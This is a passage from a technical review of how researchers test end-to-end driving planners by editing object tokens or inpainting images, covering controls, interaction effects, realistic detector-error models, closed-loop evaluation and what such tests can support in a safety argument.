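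The same study contains a reasonable defence of ordinary patching. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on units outside their normal range. But the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of unit values was unusual, so the 0.8% figure is very weak evidence that such cases are rare. The standard edits also didn't include zeroing, the method Guo and colleagues used on SparseDrive.

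To adapt the test to planners, a researcher could delete an agent, hold the planning module's units within the ranges they have in ordinary drives with a similar plan, and check whether the plan still changes. This requires sorting plans into groups such as stopping, slowing and keeping speed, because the test compares runs with the same output.

Some edits that look inconsistent resemble ordinary detection errors. Dropping a car's track query from UniAD leaves the planner in much the same state as when the detector misses a car, which happens regularly. This argument applies to dropping a query but not to filling it with zeros.

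### Whether the token means what its label says

The label on a PlanT row is true by definition, because the simulator supplies the row and the researcher can read it. The detector labels a learned query by decoding a box and a class from its vector, but the vector may also describe the lane, a neighbouring car or the ego vehicle's motion, none of which the box would show.

Labels are riskiest when researchers edit only part of a vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such an edit can seem to confirm a wrong label. Suppose a query contains two numbers. The first is 1 when the lead car is braking and 0 otherwise, but the planner never uses it. The planner would brake if the second rose above 0.3, but in normal driving the second is always 0. The query is therefore (1, 0) in a braking scene and (0, 0) in a free-flowing one.

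A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together, stands for "the lead car is braking". To test this, the researcher puts the braking query's component along the diagonal into the free-flowing query. The result is (0.5, 0.5), and the planner brakes, which seems to confirm the label. But the effect came entirely from the second number, which was 0 in both original scenes. Copying the whole vector would have exposed the mistake, because it would have given (1, 0) and no braking.

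Automatic searches make this more likely. Liu and Chen trained an optimiser to find the direction that best switched a model's answer. On the pronoun task, in models with the more detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of successful edits worked mainly through those pathways. The planted route was easier for the optimiser to use than the model's own. A driving researcher who keeps adjusting an edit until the planner brakes is running a similar search by hand.

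Replacing a whole query with the corresponding query from a matched scene avoids the two-number problem, though it can't show that the query describes only one car. Edits to single learned features are more exposed to these problems. *Driving the Wrong Way* uses gradients to pick out promising features of a driving model, then sets each one to its average over the dataset and measures the effect. Setting the feature to its average is a true intervention, so it is better evidence than the gradients, but it doesn't show whether the feature's name is right.

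Labels can also be tested by predicting the result of an edit. If a query stands for the lead car, replacing it with a query (and box) for a similar car 10 metres farther away should lengthen the plan and shift the forecast for that car by about 10 metres. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce both changes.

### What a changed plan shows

If the edit is clean, the state is plausible, and the label is correct, a changed plan shows that the planner relies on the object in that scene. PlanT 2.0's response to the cones is an example. The change doesn't show whether that reliance is justified. When objects are redundant, editing one can leave the plan unchanged even though the planner relies on it.

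If editing a vector in a camera-based planner causes a large change in the plan, this shows that the plan depends on that vector, assuming the edit didn't trigger something abnormal. An unchanged plan is much harder to interpret. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known example from GPT-2, an early language model. Some of its attention heads have little measured effect until researchers disable the heads that normally do the same job, and then these backup heads take over. A BEV grid could compensate for a deleted query in the same way.

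Disabling more of a network can change its output less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling the 26 heads known to perform a task in GPT-2 lowered its preference for the right answer by 4.7 units, while disabling all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. So deleting a car's query could move a plan further than removing every trace of the car.

### What pixel edits do better, and where they go wrong

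A pixel edit that removes a car from every camera image leaves no trace of it there for the network to encode in the grid, the car's own query or a neighbour's query. Stored frames and the ego vehicle's speed may still reflect the car, so the researcher has to edit the earlier images too. Pixel edits test perception and planning together, and they work on models that have no object tokens. The network also computes its later states from an image, whereas the researcher sets a zeroed query directly.

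It is hard to edit an image so that only the car changes. The lead car hides part of the road, and possibly a pedestrian, so an inpainting model, which fills in a masked part of an image, has to invent what was behind the car. The car also affects pixels outside its outline. *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) therefore removes an object's shadows and reflections along with it, as well as things that make no sense without it, such as the leash of a removed dog. For a car at night, this would include the glow of its brake lights on a wet road.

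A pixel edit can also change which neighbouring objects the detector finds. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector can return different objects from a cropped image than from the same region of the full image, because the crop changes the context. Inpainting changes the context too. If painting out the lead car causes the detector to miss the parked car beside it, the edit has removed both cars from the detector's output.

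Large objects also need large edits. In the object-removal study *What Do They See?*, the most influential object in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for the second most influential. The larger objects' greater influence may be appropriate, because large objects are often close. But a larger repainted area also gives the model more artificial content to react to, and object size alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

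The same study measured the effect of random sampling by running the driving model three times on the same images with different random seeds. Only 39.7% of the objects ranked in a scene's top three stayed there across the runs, and only 5.7% of all objects kept exactly the same rank. A ranking from one run would be close to useless for this model, however good the inpainting was.

### Removing objects that a driving model mentions

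The most careful object-removal study so far concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and generate a short explanation of their next action, followed by a trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed an object that the model's explanation had named as important, then had the model generate a new explanation and trajectory.

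They first compared three removal tools. Five people each rated 100 edited clips from 1 to 5, judging whether each clip looked real before seeing the original, then comparing the two. The best tool, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. Its lead was largest in removing shadows, reflections and other side effects, where it scored 4.67 and the others 3.44 and 3.21.

Manalu and colleagues had to remove the object from every frame and camera view in which it was visible. They corrected the masks by hand and discarded cases where traces of the object remained, such as the red glare of a removed car's taillights. This left 157 objects for the Alpamayo-1.5 model, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They compared runs with the same random seed so that they wouldn't mistake sampling differences for effects of the edit.

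After the removals, the new explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, but the trajectories didn't always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated an explanation that it would move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, the new explanation was that it would move left because of another vehicle, yet the trajectory stayed roughly the same. The researchers see this as a gap between explanation and action. The result also suggests that the original trajectory didn't depend much on the truck.

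Manalu and colleagues also measured how far each plan moved when they blanked the cameras. On the dataset used for object removal, the average shift was 3.28 metres for Alpamayo-1.5, 3.24 for Alpamayo-R1 and 2.58 for AutoVLA. A removal that moved the plan by 0.6 metres would therefore be 18% of the blanking effect for Alpamayo-1.5 and 23% for AutoVLA.

Blanking the camera images is a useful reference within one model, but other edits could have a larger effect. Blanking has little effect on a planner that hardly uses its cameras, so even a trivial shift would be a large percentage of that effect. Blank images are also very different from anything in normal driving. Manalu and colleagues don't report an average trajectory shift for object removal, so their study doesn't show how much a typical object mattered relative to blanking.

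The choice of objects also limits the study. If a model braked for a mailbox but attributed the braking to traffic, the study would never test the mailbox. The edits left the vehicle's past motion unchanged, so that motion could still reflect the removed object. Human raters can also miss flaws in the edits that a network may react to.

### Combining the two edits

Suppose a planner's path covers 14 metres behind the braking lead car. Removing the car from the images lengthens the path to 20 metres, a change of 6. Deleting only the car's token lengthens it to 18 metres, a change of 4. The token edit's score on Wang and Lu's measure is 4/6, or about 0.67 of the pixel edit's effect.

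The other 2 metres could have come through any route except the token, not just the BEV features. In UniAD, that could mean the grid, the ego query or the queries of neighbouring cars. VAD's planner doesn't read the grid directly, and SparseDrive has no grid. The 2 metres may also include the planner's reaction to the inpainting, or an error in the 4-metre figure caused by whatever replaced the token.

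Even with perfect edits, effects through different routes may not add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the total effect of a change into three parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{token alone} + \text{other routes alone} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when the token and the other traces are present together. It can be negative when either would be enough by itself. Deleting the token from the original run measures the token's effect alone plus the interaction, which here add up to 4 metres. The other traces alone account for 2 metres, because the plan is still that much shorter with the token gone.

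To separate the token's own effect from the interaction, the researcher needs a fourth run that uses the images without the car but puts the original token back. If this shortens the 20-metre plan by $r$ metres, the token alone accounts for $r$ and the interaction is $4 - r$.

| Plan after restoring the token | Token alone | Other routes alone | Interaction | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
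| 16 m | 4 m | 2 m | 0 m | The effects simply add up |
| 19 m | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | The token matters mainly when other traces support it |
| 14 m | 6 m | 2 m | −2 m | The token is enough, and the other traces are a partial backup |

All three rows are consistent with the original 6 and 4 metres, but they differ greatly in the effect of the other routes. With the token in place, removing all the other traces would lengthen the plan by 2 metres in the first row, 5 in the second and 0 in the third.

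The interaction is zero if everything after the edit is affine, meaning that it only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds them up and adds constants. Planners aren't affine, because softmax attention isn't, and SparseDrive's collision check can reject a candidate outright because of one car. The interaction also tends to be small when the two inputs are nearly the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of language models by deletion and by restoration. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a task where the inputs differed by one word, but fell as low as 0.10 on tasks with larger changes. Removing a braking car is probably a large change for a planner.

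To find out how much the BEV grid contributes in UniAD, the researcher would start again from the images without the car and restore first only the grid cells around the car's location, then those cells and the car's token together. The cells have to come from the original run because the edited images produce cells that show an empty road. A restored token also needs its original box, position and stored history.

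A restored token with no matching object in the grid is unusual but possible, because a detector sometimes reports a car that isn't there. A planner trained with such false detections may have learned to discount a car that appears in a token but not in the grid. This would be sensible, and it would produce a positive interaction.

### Controls for both kinds of edit

| Control | Used for | What it can reveal |
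|---|---|---|
| Repaint the image without removing anything | Pixel edits | A reaction to the editing tool |
| Repaint an area of the same shape where there is no object | Pixel edits | A reaction to the repainted patch |
| Repeat the removal with another inpainting model | Pixel edits | Dependence on one tool's style |
| Compare all detections before and after | Pixel edits | An object that is still detected, or neighbours that changed |
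| Put the original token back into its own run | Token edits | A fault in the editing procedure |
| Delete a slot that represents empty road | Token edits | The effect of deletion itself |
| Try several replacement values | Token edits | Dependence on one arbitrary choice |
| Use the same seed, then repeat with others | Both | Random variation in the plan |

A study that removes objects by repainting images could considerably overstate their importance if it doesn't also test repainting without removal. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) ran this control on 500 examples with a model that answers questions about images. Repainting alone shifted the model's answer probabilities by 0.035 on average, and removing an object shifted them by a further 0.061. The paper rightly concludes that repainting artifacts don't explain the whole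 effect, but by these figures, repainting alone produced more than a third as much change as a removal.

In medical imaging, *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) goes further. It compares the edit that erases a lesion with a control edit made with the same tool, in the same shape and on the same image, that leaves the lesion in place. Another control edits a ring around the lesion, in case the model has learned to react to any change at that site. A driving version might repaint the road around the lead car but leave the car unchanged.

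Another check is to repeat the experiment with a different editing tool. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this with an older inpainting model that works on a different principle and can leave more visible flaws, and its main findings held. Getting the same result with two quite different tools is better evidence than a high realism score for one.

### Studies that come close to using both

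No published study appears to have removed the same object from a planner's images and from its tokens, then compared the plans. Guo and colleagues list combining query edits with generated images as future work. *What Do They See?* compares a driving model's hidden states before and after inpainting removes an object, which shows where in the network the removal has an effect. Finding which of those states the plan depends on would also require editing inside the model.

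Zhang and colleagues added noise to UniAD's images and to the inputs of its later modules during robustness training, but they didn't remove a particular car. Pham Cong and colleagues insert hypothetical objects into a planner's object list to find places where an unseen object would change its action, then examine those parts of the image at higher resolution. On three driving datasets, their method produced the same action as a full high-resolution image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. They use the list edit to choose which parts of the image to examine, so the two steps don't test the same object.

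Outside driving, *V-SEAM* (2025) alters objects, attributes or relations in an image, then patches internal states to find the modules that help restore the correct answer. This resembles the restoration run described above.

Manalu and colleagues came closest with a driving model, although they edited text instead of object tokens. In some experiments they kept the images and rewrote the model's explanation, and in others they removed an object and let the model write a new explanation. Reversing the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's plan by 0.64 metres more than a harmless paraphrase did, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. They didn't test the original explanation with the object removed, which would show whether the explanation can still affect the plan when the object it mentions is gone.

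## What these edits miss about perception

In a camera-based planner, a token edit takes effect only after perception has finished. It can show how the plan changes when the lead car has no token. It can't show why a detector would miss the car, put it in the wrong place or report a car that isn't there. The total risk depends on both parts of the system:

$$P(\text{bad plan}) = \sum_{\epsilon} P(\epsilon)\,P(\text{bad plan} \mid \epsilon)$$

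Here $\epsilon$ ranges over the possible perception errors, including no error. Token edits give evidence about only the second factor. Suppose that deleting a pedestrian's token produces a dangerous plan in 90% of scenes for one system and in 30% for another. If the first system's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the second's misses one in 20, the risk of a dangerous plan caused by a miss is 0.09% per pedestrian for the first system and 1.5% for the second. The second system does better on the token test, although its risk from misses is about 17 times as high.

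Even the second factor comes out right only if the edit resembles a real error.

### A deleted token and a missed car

| | Deleted token | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Objects affected | Any object with a token, often in plain view | More often distant, half-hidden or badly lit objects |
| Duration | As long as the researcher repeats the edit | May come and go between frames |
| Neighbouring objects | Their tokens stay as they were | The same rain or obstruction may affect them too |
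| BEV grid | Usually a clear trace of the object | A clear, faint or distorted trace |

A deletion test can make a planner look safer or less safe than it is, because deleting a car's token may not leave the same trace of the car as a real detection miss. Deleting the token of a clearly visible car in UniAD leaves a strong pattern in the bird's-eye-view grid, which may still make the planner brake. A car that the detector missed in heavy rain may have left only a faint pattern, so the test would overstate the planner's safety. VAD's planner doesn't read the grid, but after a real miss one of its low-confidence queries may still hold some information about the car, so a test that removed that query too would exaggerate the danger.

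There is some evidence that when a planner fails to detect a real object, its tokens still hold useful information. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small monitoring network on the agent and planning tokens of four finished planners, including UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive. The monitor predicts whether a plan will bring the ego vehicle within a metre of another road user, which they count as a collision. Depending on the planner, 10.6% to 20.7% of these collisions involved an object it hadn't detected.

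When the planner had not detected the object it hit, the monitor ranked a colliding plan above a safe one 82% to 89% of the time, about as often as when the planner had detected the object. But at a fixed false-alarm rate, the monitor caught fewer of the collisions with undetected objects. In one simulated crash, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead and the monitor gave no warning.

The tokens therefore contain some information that helps predict collisions with undetected objects, but it may come from the general setting, such as a crowded junction, rather than from the object itself. A researcher could test this by painting the missed object out of the images and checking whether the predicted risk falls.

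How long a miss lasts also matters. UniAD keeps a lost track for two seconds, so a car that disappears for one frame may hardly affect its plan. PlanT has no memory, so a car that flickers in and out of its list could make it alternate between braking and accelerating. Deleting a car in a single frame doesn't test either effect.

### Finding the cause before the token exists

Position errors between frames can also give an object a false speed. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted published driving models to new vehicles. One detector was trained at two frames per second. When they ran it at ten, it gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres per second. The detector corrects an object's speed by dividing its apparent shift by the time since the last update. A position error of 4 centimetres therefore looks like 0.4 metres per second over a tenth of a second,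 but only 0.08 over half a second.

Updating the detector twice a second removed the false speeds. When Zhu and colleagues kept this slower rate but labelled the frames as a tenth of a second apart, the false speeds returned, at 1.90 metres per second. Together, these results show that the time interval was the cause. Editing the speed in a finished token would show only whether the planner brakes for a parked car that seems to creep forward.

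Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, traced a much larger failure in the same way. When they tested their planner on synthetic images simulating cameras shifted one metre along the vehicle, its average L2 error rose from 0.49 to 6.61 metres. The network uses the cameras' positions to estimate where each pixel lies in space. When they kept the new images but gave the network the old camera positions, which were now wrong, the error fell to 0.51 metres.

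The unfamiliar position values caused nearly all of the failure, and the images caused very little. Restoring the old values for only the four side cameras reduced the error to 1.30 metres, while restoring them for only the front and rear cameras reduced it to 5.62 metres. Deleting objects further downstream could not have revealed this.

### Why random noise is a poor model of detection errors

A simple way to imitate a detector's errors is to shift each true box by a random amount and drop a fixed share of the boxes. Real errors are less independent. If a detector misses each of two parked cars in 10% of scenes, it would miss both in 1% of scenes if the errors were independent. But if it misses them only when a passing truck blocks its view of both, it misses both in 10% of scenes.

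*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) describes several other error patterns in camera-based detectors. These detectors estimate direction better than distance, so their position errors tend to lie along the line of sight. They may also report the same car twice at different distances, or make similar heading errors for a group of parked cars. Adding independent noise to the true boxes reproduces none of these patterns.

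They trained a generative network, also called EMPERROR, to produce the errors that a particular detector would make in a given scene, including objects that don't exist. The table compares it with two simpler models of the errors of DETR3D, a camera-based detector. Each number measures the gap between the imitation and the real detector across confidence levels, so lower is better:

| Error model | Precision | Position | Heading | Velocity |
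|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random noise in every scene | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| Random noise fitted to each object | 0.061 | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.204 |
| EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |

Fitting the noise to each object removes most of the gap in heading. EMPERROR's remaining advantage is mainly in position, velocity and false detections.

Hanselmann and colleagues then gave these artificial detections to a planner trained by imitation. The planned path collided with another object in 3.20% of scenes with real detections from BEVFormer, and in 3.36% with typical errors from EMPERROR. When they searched for harmful errors within a plausible range, the rate rose to 6.20%, which is 85% higher than with typical errors. The same search raised the collision rate by 65% and 75% for two other detectors.

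The errors in the successful attacks on DETR3D were no larger than the detector's real ones, which suggests that the arrangement of the errors mattered more than their size. The search looked for the worst case, so 6.20% isn't an estimate of how often the planner would fail on the road. The tests were also open-loop, and EMPERROR produces boxes instead of the learned queries that UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive pass to their planners. Hanselmann and colleagues name learned features as a next step.

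### Real detections in closed loop

Zhu and colleagues gave real detections to two planners in 16-second closed-loop tests based on a recorded drive through a city centre. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules, and Diffusion Planner is a neural network. The table gives the percentage of test events that each planner completed successfully. Detection accuracy (mAP) runs from 0 to 1. "Adapted" means the researchers had corrected the detector for the new cameras.

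| Source of the objects | mAP | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | n/a | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| Detector A, as released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Detector A, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Detector B, as released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Detector B, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Detector C, as released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Detector C, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

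Detection errors lowered PDM-Closed's performance by 7 to 18 percentage points. Diffusion Planner did better with four of the six sets of detections than with the true objects. It collided in 29.5% of events even with perfect information, so perhaps some missed detections removed objects it had been reacting to badly. The differences are small enough that chance could explain part of them.

Detector A's accuracy was close to zero before it was adapted, yet PDM-Closed still completed 71.4% of events. Many of the events evidently don't depend on accurate detection, so a high overall success rate is weak evidence that perception works. Detection accuracy also doesn't reliably predict driving performance. After both detectors were adapted, detector C was less accurate than detector A, but PDM-Closed drove better with detector C.

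In an older example, PlanT's 2022 score fell from 81.36 to 57.66 when it used a perception module, partly because the module did not cover the area behind the vehicle and reached only 16 metres to each side instead of 30.

Results from Renz and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this narrower view mattered. PlanT scored 72.86 with true positions but no view to the rear, so losing the rear view accounts for 8.5 of the 23.7 points. They didn't narrow PlanT's side view, but their comparison planner, PlanCNN, lost 10.8 points when they reduced its side view from 30 to 19.2 metres. If PlanT would lose about as much, the narrower view explains about 19 points in total.

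This estimate is very uncertain because PlanCNN is a different network and PlanT's scores varied by 5 or 6 points between runs. The perception module also had to estimate the route, so route errors may explain part of the rest.

### Objects that never reach the planner

PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit roadside fences in a scenario where oncoming vehicles cut slightly into its lane. The rule-based expert allows for the fence by leaving oncoming traffic less room. But Gerstenecker and colleagues did not include fences in PlanT 2.0's object list, and the planner's road image, with cells half a metre wide, is too coarse to show them reliably.

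A researcher can't delete or move a fence that has no row in the planner's input. The researcher could add a row for it as a static object, but all static objects in the training data came from construction sites, so the planner might treat the fence like a line of cones. If the planner avoided the fence, the edit would show that it can use such information when someone supplies it, but it would still hit the fence without the edit.

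CADET can also miss perception failures because Guo and colleagues compute plausibility from detected boxes, so an undetected pedestrian gets no score. Suppose instead that a query for the pedestrian remains, with a confidence of 0.05. Even directly in the vehicle's path and with a class weight of 1.2, the pedestrian's plausibility is only 0.06. If the planner ignores the query, its influence and final score are close to zero. CADET would then report no problem while the ego vehicle drove towards the pedestrian.

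An audit can catch real objects that have no token if it starts from annotated objects instead of the planner's own detections. It would list every real object in or near the vehicle's path and check each one for a matching token. This works only if the annotations are complete.

Holtz and colleagues found serious flaws in the labels of Bench2Drive's training data, which contain more than 13,000 simulated drives. Parked vehicles are labeled only in CARLA's Town12 and Town13. Many traffic signs and pedestrians have boxes in the wrong place, and some traffic lights have incomplete labels.

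A detector trained on these labels learns to report moving cars and, in most towns, to ignore parked ones. Holtz and colleagues warn that the planner can then use this difference as a shortcut. It could treat the existence of a token as a sign that a car is moving. If a researcher added a token for a parked car, the planner might brake as if the car were about to pull out, and the edit alone wouldn't show that the labels were the cause. An audit that used the same labels would also count a correctly detected parked car as a false detection.

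### Detected but ignored

In some tests, most crashes happen even though perception worked reasonably well. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines crashes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that places other vehicles in the ego vehicle's way or on a collision course with it. The planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.8% of SparseDrive's collisions and in 95.9% of those of DiffusionDrive, a later, similar planner. These results are a good reason to study planners through their tokens.

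The study counts a vehicle as detected if the planner found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so a car it detected only intermittently could still count. The staged threats are also close and easy to see, which may be why the share of undetected objects is lower than the 10.6% to 20.7% that Xiong and colleagues found on real recordings.

A detected object can also have a badly placed box. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that SparseDrive's collision rate fell by nearly 30% when it was retrained with a loss that emphasises the parts of each box most relevant to the ego vehicle's safety. This suggests that perception plays more than a negligible part in its collisions.

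*Fail2Drive* includes examples of both planning and perception failures in TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar. On a blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but planned to drive at full speed. In another scene, an obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data, but the network produced no box for it. A researcher could investigate the first crash by editing what the planner receives, but the second requires testing the detector.

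It can be difficult to tell whether a driving model failed to detect an object or detected it but didn't use that information in its plan. Suppose that adding a stop sign to the camera image changes the encoder's features but not the plan. The features may represent only a red patch. To check whether they identify a stop sign, a researcher could train a small classifier on them and test whether it can distinguish new stop signs from similar red objects. If it can and the plan still doesn't change, the planner is probably not using information that the features contain.

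### Do findings from PlanT transfer to camera-based planners?

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that their PlanT 2.0 findings can probably be transferred to sensor-based planners in CARLA, because most of the faults come from the training data and the expert. Their later benchmark, *Fail2Drive*, provides a partial test. TransFuser++ and SimLingo both learned from the same expert, PDM-Lite, and all three planners then faced altered construction sites:

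| Planner | What it receives | Object removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | True object list | Cones | 100 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | Main warning sign | 33.15 | 0 |
| SimLingo | Front camera | Main warning sign | 75.74 | 56.12 |

The broad conclusion transfers well, since all three planners rely to some extent on the usual appearance of a construction site. However, PlanT 2.0 depends on the cones, while TransFuser++ depends on the sign. Gerstenecker and colleagues think that TransFuser++ has learned the sign's typical shape in lidar data. Anyone who assumed that it shared PlanT 2.0's weakness would have removed the cones and missed its dependence on the sign.

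Other results are similarly mixed. Like PlanT 2.0, SimLingo collided more often when an ordinary car replaced the emergency vehicle at a junction. But at the construction site beside the lane, PlanT 2.0 swerved, while SimLingo only slowed down and prepared to change lanes, and it usually drove on.

The same score can also have different causes. In one scenario, there is a wall across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road on it. The scores of all four planners in the detailed analysis (the three above and HiP-AD) fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo planned its path along the road in the picture. PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images, so the picture can't have caused its low score.

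Sensor-based planners also have faults that PlanT 2.0 can't have. When parked cars stood at unusual angles, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted the standard angle from the training data. HiP-AD was also more likely to mistake an animal for a pedestrian if the animal had clearly visible, human-like legs. It's therefore reasonable to use a finding from PlanT 2.0 to choose what to test in a camera-based planner, but not to assume that the planner will behave the same way.

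### What a safety argument can claim

A safety argument presents evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Token edits can support conditional claims, such as that the planner brakes in the tested scenes when it receives an accurate token for a pedestrian in its path, or that it doesn't swerve for mailboxes in those scenes. These claims apply only to the tested version of the network, and they don't support the claim that the vehicle will brake for pedestrians, because the perception system may not produce an accurate token.

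That claim also needs tests of perception that report accuracy by conditions such as distance, weather and occlusion, not just on average. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* compares nine detectors on nuScenes and finds that detectors with better standard scores don't necessarily have better safety scores. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* proposes rating each error by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision. These ratings can identify dangerous errors without running a planner, but they can't show how a particular planner would respond.

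Researchers need to feed the detector's measured errors to the planner over successive frames, preserving which objects are missed together and which are missed in some frames but detected in others. For planners that read learned features, they need to record the features from real failures, because altering boxes wouldn't reproduce the traces those failures leave.

Finally, the whole system has to drive in closed loop from its sensors. Pham Cong and colleagues show one way to isolate the effect of perception in such a test. Their steering program gets no information about other road users, and a separate braking program reacts only to the objects that perception reports. They ran each perception system on 155 simulated routes with three seeds and used the simulator's true positions to count missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. Braking could not have prevented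 most of the collisions on these routes, so counting all collisions would have been a poor measure of perception. They describe the result as a test of braking behaviour, not driving safety.

If a detector misses pedestrians with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no miss in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Deleting 30,000 pedestrian tokens would not count toward that total, because the detector had already found those pedestrians.
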